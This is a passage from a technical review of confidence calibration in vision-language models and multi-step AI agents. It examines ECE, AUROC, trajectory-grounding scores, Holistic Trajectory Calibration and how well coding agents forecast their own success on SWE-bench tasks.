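Before training, noise lowered the score by about 2%, and two of the other changes raised it slightly. The larger drop under noise after training was expected, because the training rewarded a gap in confidence between clean and noisy images. The drops under the other three changes are better evidence, because the training pairs contained only noise. But a new viewpoint doesn't necessarily hide anything, so the drop of 1.29 under that change may be unwarranted.

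ECE was still above 62% after training, so confidence can respond to a bad picture and still be far too high. Before training, none of the changes raised ECE by as much as 2 points. If confidence had held steady while accuracy collapsed, ECE would have risen by about as much as accuracy fell. The changes therefore probably reduced accuracy only slightly on MathVision, where the model already got only 23% right. The steep fall in accuracy reported at the start of the paper must come from heavier noise or easier questions.

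Clearer cases come from tasks that models do well on clean images. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 food photos with four possible labels each. In severe low light, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points, to 87%. ECE was 0.65, the difference between 87% and 22%. Under most milder damage, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.12, because the model's confidence was always near 90%, which happened to be close to its accuracy.

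Under mild damage, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions, while the written percentages were typically near 0.5. Some of these figures are fragile, because a model with 99% accuracy on 100 photos makes only one mistake, and its AUROC then depends on how that one answer ranks. In severe low light, the token probabilities were barely better than chance.

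Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog, measured by visibility in metres, to 1,000 street and outdoor scenes. They asked five models with 2 to 5 billion parameters to identify the object inside a red box from four options. At a visibility of about 2 metres, accuracy was at chance, or about 25%, but four of the models still had mean token confidence of 0.68 to 0.84 and mean written confidence of 0.61 to 1.00. Even the lowest of those figures is about 36 points too high. The fifth model was underconfident throughout, and its token confidence rose and fell with its accuracy.

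When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models' choice of that option tracked the loss of accuracy well. The fog therefore affected their answers, but not the confidence number they attached to an answer. Fauzan and Surya also found that the five standard fog settings in a widely used robustness test correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. Accuracy collapsed at around 12 to 16 metres, so a study using only the standard settings would have missed the failure.

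All of these models are small, and the best evidence on larger ones is old. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones. Calibration error rose as the researchers added noise or blur to the images, most clearly on the hard questions. The models sometimes refused to answer questions about badly damaged images, which may have lowered the error.

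### Swapping, masking and "wait"

A model that reasons in words writes a trajectory after it sees the image and before it gives a confidence score. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the score depends on that trajectory, which they split into a description of the image, the reasoning and the answer. The model then gives its confidence from 0 to 10. Their two main models are Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it that Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained in *VL-Calibration* to give separate, better calibrated scores for what it saw and how it reasoned.

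In the first test, the researchers swapped the description or the reasoning for a version written by another model, or swapped the answer for a different one. They compared the probabilities of the possible confidence scores under two versions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. They counted a value of 0.1 or less as almost no change. The table gives the share of such cases on four mathematics benchmarks.

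| Part swapped | Before calibration training | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The figures for image descriptions don't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that confidence is largely independent of the trajectory and that calibration training can make this worse. The alternative descriptions were meant to use different wording while staying consistent with the image and keeping the same final answer. Two accurate descriptions of one picture deserve the same confidence, so the rise from 40% to 82–90% could even be an improvement, because the score became less sensitive to phrasing. The rise was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter versions, from 64–73% to 70–79%.

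Nearly unchanged confidence is harder to justify when the answer was swapped, because a wrong answer should get less confidence than a right one. But some comparisons were between two substitute answers, which may both have been wrong and deserved equally low confidence. The divergence also doesn't account for how far apart two scores are. If a model split its probability evenly between scores of 9 and 2 and then moved a third of the total from 9 to 2, its mean confidence would drop by 23 points, but the case would still count as almost unchanged.

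The second test masked some or all of the model's own trajectory, so the model couldn't attend to it while producing the confidence score. Confidence fell modestly as the masked share grew from 0% to 75%, then rose at 100%. If the model relied on what it had written, confidence would be expected to fall steadily. But the model could still see the question, the picture and the answer, so it could in principle check the answer directly. Text with three-quarters of its tokens missing at random is also a strange input, which may lower confidence more than having no text does.

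The third test examines hesitation markers such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's trajectories and 57.2% of the calibrated model's. The researchers cut each trajectory just before the marker and again after the sentence that followed, kept the final answer fixed, and measured confidence at both points. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the calibrated one, and it showed no general tendency to fall.

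So the calibrated model's confidence changed more often here, which doesn't fit the claim that calibration training weakened the link. Confidence also shouldn't fall after every "wait". If the "wait" begins a correction that leads to the final answer, confidence in that answer should rise. The test would be more informative if it separated hesitations that led to a correction from those that didn't.

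### The trajectory-grounding score

Yang and colleagues turn the masking and swapping tests into a metric, the trajectory-grounding score (TGS), which has two forms. Let μ be the mean confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the probabilities of the scores 0 to 10. The first form compares confidence with the model's own trajectory τ visible and with it fully masked:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

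The second form compares a good trajectory with one that has a single planted error in the description, the reasoning or the answer:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(C \mid \text{good}) - \mu(C \mid \text{flawed})\right]$$

The reported TGS-pair is the average over the three kinds of error. Both scores can range from −1 to 1, and Yang and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign that confidence depends on the trajectory in the right direction. These are their averages over ten benchmarks:

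| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| Same, after calibration training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Same, after calibration training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

A model can have an ECE of 0.081 and a negative TGS-self because ECE uses only the confidence scores from normal operation, while TGS-self also uses the scores given when the model's reasoning is masked. Suppose a model's confidence depends on how hard the question is but not on its own reasoning. It gives 90% confidence on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, and it gives 50% on 100 hard ones and gets 50 right. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.74, close to the calibrated 8B model's. If masking its reasoning happens to raise the scores slightly, to 92% and 52%, TGS-self is −0.02 but ECE is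 still 0.

A more serious problem is that TGS-self can be zero even when a model's confidence depends heavily on its trajectory, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model ignores the trajectory. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence when its reasoning is masked. When the reasoning is visible, it gives 90% to the half of its answers with sound reasoning and 30% to the half with flawed reasoning, and it is calibrated at both levels. The increases and decreases in confidence cancel, so TGS-self is exactly 0. Any model that is calibrated both with and without its trajectory must score 0, because its mean confidence equals its accuracy in both cases.

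A positive score isn't necessarily good either. The original 8B model was badly calibrated, and most models of this kind err towards overconfidence. If it was overconfident here too, its score of 0.079 means that its own text made it more so. The negative scores are also tiny. Their 95% intervals are −0.037 to 0.013 for the 4B model, which includes zero, and −0.029 to −0.005 for the 8B model. Comparing AUROC with and without the trajectory would be a better test, as it would show whether the reasoning helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

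### Is text from another model a fair test?

TGS-pair avoids the cancelling problem because the researchers know which trajectory is good. Its weakness is that the model under test has to rate text it didn't write. Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the good trajectories after being given the correct answer, and a smaller model added errors to the descriptions and the reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that text models give an answer more credit when it is presented as their own, so a model's confidence in text written by other models may behave differently from its confidence in normal use. When Yang and colleagues replaced the 72B writer with smaller ones, the scores stayed below 0.1, but all the writers came from the same model family.

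The planted errors are also subtle. The flawed descriptions and reasoning differ from the good ones by a median of under 2% of their words. A separate model comparing the two versions side by side identified the flawed one in about 72–76% of pairs (guessing would get 50%). If it guessed whenever it couldn't spot the error, it spotted only about half of them. Even so, a model that spotted half of the errors and cut its confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 each time would score 0.3, well above the 0.05 to 0.08 in the table.

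How far confidence should fall is less clear than the metric assumes. When the error is in the description or the reasoning, the correct final answer is unchanged, so a model that could confirm it from the picture would be right to keep its confidence high. This objection is weaker for the calibrated model, whose separate scores are supposed to rate the description and the reasoning themselves. Its low result for descriptions is therefore a real shortcoming.

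On balance, the evidence supports the claim that these models' written confidence responds weakly to errors in a trajectory and that ECE doesn't reveal this, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. There is less support for the claim that calibration training weakens the response further. TGS-pair fell by only 0.006 for the 4B model and 0.019 for the 8B model, with overlapping intervals in both cases. Both models are small by 2026 standards and come from one family. InternVL3.5-8B, the only model tested from outside that family, scored similarly but is built on a Qwen language model. Nobody has yet run these tests on frontier models, and most of the tests need token probabilities or control over the model's attention, which developers of closed models rarely offer.

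### Many cases or a single one

For many decisions, calibration on average is enough. If a hospital processes 10,000 scans at a calibrated 90% confidence, it can expect about 1,000 errors and plan its staffing accordingly. The expected total is the same whether the model based that confidence on the scan itself or on a familiar type of question. The estimate is reliable only while the questions and images stay similar to those used to check the calibration.

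The calibrated models' results on other tasks show how easily that condition fails. The calibrated 8B model had an average ECE of 0.081 on the ten main benchmarks, but 0.246 on GQA, a benchmark of everyday photos, and 0.344 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. The calibrated 4B model did slightly worse than the original 4B model on both. A model whose confidence depends on familiar question types would be expected to fail in this way, though weak dependence on the trajectory may not be the cause here.

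Someone deciding about a single image needs a confidence signal specific to that image. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be far too confident on a small group of cases, such as scans too dark to read. A radiologist looking at one of those scans could not tell from the model's overall calibration that the score was too high.

Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model answers, which is the simplest remedy for dark or foggy pictures but wouldn't catch a clear picture that the model ignores. Zhang suggests using the blur test as a signal, because if blurring the evidence doesn't change the output, the answer may not depend on the evidence. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a whole-image version of this signal detected errors on mathematics and science questions with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87, though on only 34 and 46 questions. On the three perception benchmarks,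 its AUROC was typically between 0.45 and 0.60, and plain token confidence was the best signal in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

A probe inside the model might take less computation than running the model twice. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect answers that resemble what the model produces with no image. On matched pairs of answers about the same picture, simple probes of a 2-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model were right 57–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes that compared both answers in a pair reached 71–97%, but a deployed system usually has only one answer. The labels were also approximate, because a model may have used the picture even if it gives the same answer without it.

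## How can confidence be measured when an agent takes many steps?

A confidence score for a single answer estimates the probability that the answer is right. When a coding agent takes 30 steps to fix a bug, a score of 80% could be the probability that its next edit will work, that its final answer is right, or that the whole task will succeed. The task can fail even if the final answer is right. For example, an agent that books a flight may report the correct booking reference after paying for the ticket twice.

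The confidence score also depends on when someone asks for it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the target for the score at any moment as the probability of success given the information available then.

In the coding experiments, the forecaster is a second copy of the agent's model. Before the work starts, it has the bug report and can read the code, but it can't change or run anything. During the work, it has the trajectory up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it has the finished patch. The total number of steps is unknown until a run ends, so a live system would have to ask for forecasts at fixed step counts.

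An agent's forecast of success can change during a run even if its earlier forecast was calibrated. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and gives each one a 60% chance of success at the start. Halfway through, it raises its forecast to 90% for half of the tasks and lowers it to 30% for the rest. It then solves 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated and average 60%, but only the later ones distinguish the tasks it is likely to solve from those it is likely to fail. A calibrated forecaster's average over the same tasks must equal the success rate at every stage, so an agent whose average falls from 80% to 50% was miscalibrated at one or more stages.

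*Agentic Confidence Calibration* proves that the best achievable Brier score never gets worse as more of the trajectory becomes visible. The proof applies to an ideal forecaster, but a real agent can misread the new evidence, as coding agents often do.

### Multiplying step probabilities

Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step has to be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that the task succeeds is

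$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Using the 95% confidence in the last step as the forecast for the whole task would overstate the 36% chance of success by 59 points. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses a model of this kind to explain why confidence at the last step tends to be too high. The calculation is a useful warning, but 36% is rarely the right forecast, because real errors are not independent and agents can sometimes recover from them.

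Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks. If an agent gets 99% of steps right on the easy half of its 20-step tasks and 91% right on the hard half, its average is 95%, but it completes 82% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. In the extreme case, where it gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, it completes 95%. If errors were spread evenly across steps, it would complete only 36%. An agent that gave every step 95% confidence would be calibrated at the step level in all three cases. Lin and colleagues make the general point that step-level calibration doesn't ensure calibration for the whole trajectory.

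A model also makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Asking the model to check its work did not fully remove the effect. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but that works only when the agent doesn't need the older ones. According to the summary of this research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on model size, but it disappears when the model reasons before answering.

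Self-conditioning can make the product of step accuracies too pessimistic. If every step has to be right, the first mistake fails the task, so only the accuracy on error-free histories matters. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right before its first mistake and 80% afterward. Its average step accuracy over 20-step tasks is 95%, which would predict that it completes 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, of them, but it actually completes 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%.

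Agents can also repair mistakes. If the agent that makes independent errors on 5% of steps notices and fixes four out of five, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 82% of its tasks. The actual repair rate has to be measured, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a 2025 study in which models that took a wrong turn in conversation did not recover.

The product of the step scores can also be too high. An agent that misreads the request may carry out 20 sensible steps towards the wrong goal. Multiplying step scores therefore gives neither a reliable estimate nor a bound, and most recent work predicts the outcome of the whole task directly.

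### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

In January 2026, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* introduced Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), a method that uses the token probabilities from an agent's finished run to predict whether the run succeeded. HTC summarizes the probabilities within each step, for example by their average and how unevenly they are spread, and then calculates 48 features from these summaries across the run.

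| Feature family | Number | Example | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | Change in confidence from first step to last | 0.794 |
| Position | 14 | Confidence at the first and last steps | 0.823 |
| Stability | 10 | How much token probabilities fluctuate | 0.828 |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps, tokens per step | 0.783 |
| All four | 48 | | 0.843 |

A logistic regression turns the features *x* into a confidence score:

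$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the intercept *b* are learned from runs already marked as successes or failures. One version keeps all 48 features, and a sparse version sets the weights of unhelpful ones to zero. The model is simple because labelled runs are scarce. With 100 to 400 labelled runs, its error was lower and less variable than that of the neural networks and other flexible models in the comparison.

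The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks, including SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GAIA (general assistant tasks that need several tools). The agents wrote Python code to do calculations and search the web. Each benchmark supplied at most 500 tasks. The table shows results for the sparse version of HTC.

| Benchmark | ECE, written percentage | ECE, last step rescaled | ECE, HTC | AUROC, last step rescaled | AUROC, HTC |
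|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.698 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.610 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.628 | 0.644 |

The large drop in ECE on HLE comes from an uneven comparison. The rescaled baseline uses temperature scaling, which in its usual form divides the log-odds of every score by one fitted number. That can pull a score of 95% towards 50% but never below it, so it can't correct the scores of an agent that fails most of its tasks, whereas HTC can because it has an intercept. AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, rose by just 0.016 on HLE. Its gain of 0.096 on GPQA is better evidence that the trajectory contains useful information.

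*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, by a different group, retested HTC on agents that write Bash, SQL and Python, using three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The baseline was a recalibrated score from token probabilities alone. HTC had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and language, ranging from 0.575 to 0.800, but the baseline had the lower ECE in five. HTC was therefore better at ranking runs but not consistently better calibrated. Methods that use the model's hidden states had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations. The most successful was a probe that averages the hidden states at the end of each action. These methods need access to the model's weights, whereas HTC needs only token probabilities.

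A calibrator fitted on one task doesn't always work on another. One fitted on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another factual benchmark, with an ECE of 0.070. But one fitted on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, compared with 0.031 for one fitted on HLE itself. These last two calibrators had almost the same AUROC on HLE, 0.645 and 0.644, so they ranked the runs about equally well, but the MMLU-Pro calibrator's confidence values were much further from the actual success rates.

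A change in the success rate could produce this pattern. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026), which examines predictors moved to a new agent, notes that the success rate observed at a given forecast changes with the overall success rate. Suppose someone trains a calibrator on an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and applies it to one that succeeds 30% of the time. If successful runs look the same for both agents, and failed runs do too, the lower success rate alone means that a forecast of 80% should be 53%.

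### Labels from repeated attempts

HTC adds a separate model on top of the agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* instead trains the agent to write a better percentage at each step. In its live experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters attempts each household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, six times. Each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), and that outcome becomes the label for every step of the attempt. Part of the reward for a step is the Brier reward

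$$1-(c-Y)^2.$$

At the first step, all six attempts start from the same text. If two of them succeed, the average reward is highest at a confidence of 1/3, the agent's success rate on that task. Nobody has to judge whether individual steps were correct.

In two of the four trained versions, the researchers also added a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to keep the scores away from 0 and 1. This bonus means the reward is no longer proper. For a true probability *p*, the best report is (2*p* + 0.4)/2.8, which is 14% even for a step with no chance of success. This may be why average confidence in those two versions settled near 16%, although only about 5% of their steps belonged to successful attempts.

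The paper's headline result, a rise in AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, comes from a different experiment, in which the agent trained on recordings with one attempt per task. The other two environments are TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated shopping site).

| Environment | Untrained | Trained | Step number and output length only | Trained, with those two factors removed |
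|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length beat the trained agent's confidence. The last column shows that training still added something these two quantities don't explain. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successful steps.

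### Why a pooled AUROC can mislead

A pooled AUROC compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one, even when the two attempts are at different tasks. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. It succeeds on 90% of its attempts at easy tasks and 10% of its attempts at hard ones, and it reports 90% confidence in each attempt at an easy task and 10% in each attempt at a hard one. The agent is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled AUROC is 0.90 because it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. But it gives all ten attempts at a given task the same confidence, so it can't tell which of them will succeed, and its AUROC within any one task is 0.5.

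HTC's full set of features reached an AUROC of 0.843 on seven benchmarks combined, while its sparse version reached between 0.64 and 0.82 on the seven separately. Combining benchmarks probably makes the problem easier, because a calibrator can raise its score by distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones.

A step's position in the run is the other confound. An attempt stops when it succeeds, while a failing one can continue to the step limit, so late steps come mostly from failures. A score that fell by one point per step would have a fairly good AUROC without using any information about the task.

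*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* therefore calculates AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled AUROC compares all steps and mixes task difficulty, position and the quality of the attempt.
- Between-task AUROC gives every step the average confidence for its task, which leaves only difficulty.
- Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes difficulty.
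- Depth-matched AUROC compares attempts at the same task and the same step number, so that only foresight about the particular attempt can help.

The paper also restricts some comparisons to the first three steps, where position is almost no help. These are the results for the live ALFWorld agent:

| AUROC | Untrained | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.740 | 0.742–0.799 |
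| Step number alone, all steps | 0.817 | 0.827–0.845 |
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Pooled, first step | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task, same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely confidence score at the first step was 50% for every task, and its scores began to distinguish the tasks it would fail from the others only after some feedback. The trained versions' scores did this from the first step. No trained version improved detectably at telling good attempts from bad ones, which was the criterion the researchers had fixed in advance.

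On TextWorld, the reported within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 on tasks that both versions of the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This is weak evidence that the trained agent can predict early whether it will succeed, because its average across all the tasks that it sometimes solved and sometimes failed was 0.506, about chance.

Which AUROC matters depends on the decision. A company that wants to send hard tasks to its staff before the agent starts needs confidence scores that distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. A system that runs an agent five times on the same task and keeps the most promising result needs scores that distinguish good runs of that task from bad ones. A pooled AUROC of 0.79, which is calculated across runs of different tasks, is weak evidence that the scores can do this.

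### Many steps, few outcomes

Suppose 100 runs of 50 steps each produce 5,000 confidence scores, and half the runs succeed. There are still only 100 outcomes, so the standard error of the success rate is 5 percentage points. Treating the steps as independent would give 0.7. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole tasks, with all their attempts and steps, just as it should resample whole images when several questions share one image. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* resamples whole tasks for the live agent but single steps for the recordings, and it acknowledges that the intervals for the recordings are too narrow. Steps from one run must also not appear in both the training and test data for a calibrator.

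Averaging over steps also gives long failures too much weight. The untrained ALFWorld agent succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful attempts. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have an ECE of zero over all steps, yet it would be 14 percentage points too low at the start of a task, when someone has to decide whether to let the agent begin.

The trained versions show the same conflict. The two with the lowest ECE over all steps (0.053 and 0.054) had the highest over the first three (0.133 and 0.116). The other two had an ECE of about 0.115 over all steps but about 0.05 over the first three. Training also cut the Brier score over all steps from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a forecaster that always gave the overall success rate of these steps would score in the same range. Reporting results for each stage of the run, or giving every attempt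 equal weight, avoids the problem.

Within-task comparisons use even less of the data, because they need tasks with both a success and a failure. Of the 128 ALFWorld test tasks, the untrained agent never solved 90 and always solved 18, leaving 20 with mixed outcomes. Comparisons before and after training used only the 7 to 13 tasks that had mixed outcomes both before and after. When each agent was scored on its own mixed tasks, within-task AUROC was 0.606 for the untrained agent and 0.661 for one trained version. On the seven mixed tasks they shared, however, the trained version's AUROC was 0.092 lower. The interval for that difference runs from −0.262 to 0.062, so the data are compatible with a substantial loss or a modest gain.

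More attempts per task would help, though slowly for very easy and very hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has only a 26% chance of producing both a success and a failure in six attempts. Each extra attempt at a long task also takes a lot of time. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 coding tasks with runs of up to about 15 minutes, and their 95% intervals for AUROC were typically about 0.25 wide.

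## How well do coding and search agents predict their own success?

In tests, coding agents greatly overestimate how often they will succeed, and their forecasts barely distinguish the tasks they solve from the tasks they fail. Search agents are usually overconfident too, but their confidence is a better guide to which answers are right.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues took their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. A typical solution alters about 107 lines across four files. The team tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were frontier models when the paper appeared in February 2026. A second copy of each model made the forecasts.

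| Mean forecast of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

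Claude's average predicted chance of success fell from 64% before the work to 17% during it, then rose to 61% once the patch was finished. The tasks were the same throughout, but the instructions and the evidence changed. During the work, the forecaster had to consider signs of confusion in the trajectory, whereas a finished patch may look convincing even when the work that produced it was messy.

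The drop in confidence during a task was almost no help in predicting whether the task would succeed. At each checkpoint, average forecasts for successful and failed tasks were within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the tasks it solved and by 38 on those it failed, though it should have fallen more on the failures. That difference has a p-value of 0.04, but this was one of three such tests, so the result may be due to chance.

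None of the forecasts made before or after the work scored better than giving every task the same probability. Always forecasting 35% for GPT would give a Brier score of 0.23, while its own forecasts scored between 0.31 and 0.40. The equivalent constant forecast would score 0.17 for Gemini, whose own forecasts scored between 0.51 and 0.77, and 0.20 for Claude, whose own forecasts scored between 0.26 and 0.36.

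Faulty tasks could account for part of the overconfidence. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper on coding agents, cites a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks broken, some because their instructions were incomplete or misleading. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and every attempt at them counted as a failure, the success rates on the other 70 would be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. If forecasts were also about the same on sound and broken tasks, the estimates from the standard reviews would still be too high by 22 to 46 points.

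Favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, which Kaddour and colleagues describe as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Since GPT solves more of these tasks, both models may have recognised that its patches were better, while overestimating both sets.

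### Can the forecasts separate successes from failures?

The AUROC values are close to chance. The brackets hold 95% bootstrap intervals, which the paper doesn't give for Gemini's first two values.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After, standard review | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
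| After, asked to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Kaddour and colleagues draw attention to the first two rows. In all three models, forecasts made before the work discriminated slightly better than standard reviews of the finished patch, despite using less information. The researchers find this consistency suggestive, but none of the three differences is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier forecast one time in eight, and these three aren't fully independent because they share the same 100 tasks.

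They attribute this to a plausible patch drawing attention away from the task's difficulty. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and listed the difficulty of finding the exact name of an internal setting as a risk. When given a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. This example illustrates how such an error can happen but doesn't measure its frequency.

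The paper also concludes that forecasts were worse calibrated after the work than before it, but this is clearly true only of GPT, whose ECE rose from 0.35 to 0.42. Claude's ECE hardly changed, and Gemini's fell from 0.77 to 0.66 because its 99% forecasts before the work had left so much room for improvement.

A second opinion from another model would have helped little. Before starting, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, counting a forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Their shared prediction was correct in only 13% of those cases.

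### What happens when the reviewer looks for bugs

The bug-finding prompt instructs the reviewer to look for problems before giving a forecast. This lowered average forecasts by 12 to 15 points. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering every forecast improves calibration when most attempts fail. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt reduced confidence on successful and failed patches, to find out whether it did more than lower every forecast.

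| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so its AUROC did not improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for failed patches, which suggests that the reviewer found some real faults, but neither difference is significant. In one case, a patch added a missing field to a list of defaults in a library catalogue. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another function would still leave the field out of the results and gave it 25%. The patch failed.

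Platt scaling was far better than the bug-finding prompt at removing GPT's uniform error. Applied to the standard reviews, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. It would normally leave AUROC at 0.58.

The paper doesn't state which tasks the researchers used to fit the scaling. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster that gave 35% on 100 new tasks would have an average ECE of about 0.04, so 0.01 is lower than new tasks would usually produce. Fitting the scaling to the same tasks it was scored on would explain the low ECE. The comparison with the prompt is also uneven, because only the scaling had access to recorded outcomes. A team without such records could use only the prompt.

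The conclusion that the prompt gave GPT no new information is better supported, since it follows from the near-equal drops of 11 and 12 points. But neither method makes GPT's forecasts useful for choosing which patches to check. After scaling, the forecasts would be near 35% for almost every task.

### Forecasts by the agent doing the work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the working agent itself, rather than a second copy, to forecast its success. They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older and easier benchmark of software fixes, and asked after every tool call and again after the agent had submitted its work.

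All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, while Claude Opus 4.5 did the opposite when it observed its own model's runs. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't conflict directly. Part of the contrast may come from whose work the model is judging, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that text models give more credit to an answer presented as their own.

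The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below where it started. At first, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which separated these from the tasks they went on to fail. Their confidence on the failed tasks then gradually rose too, and the gap closed. An observer deciding which runs to stop would have found these forecasts more useful early on than near the end.

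For four of the ten models, including GPT-4.1 and o1, forecasts made after submission distinguished successes from failures significantly better than forecasts made after the first tool call. This comparison covers five times as many tasks as the SWE-bench Pro one, so there is good reason to doubt that seeing the finished work generally makes forecasts less informative. Models that reason before answering were no less overconfident than the others and no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

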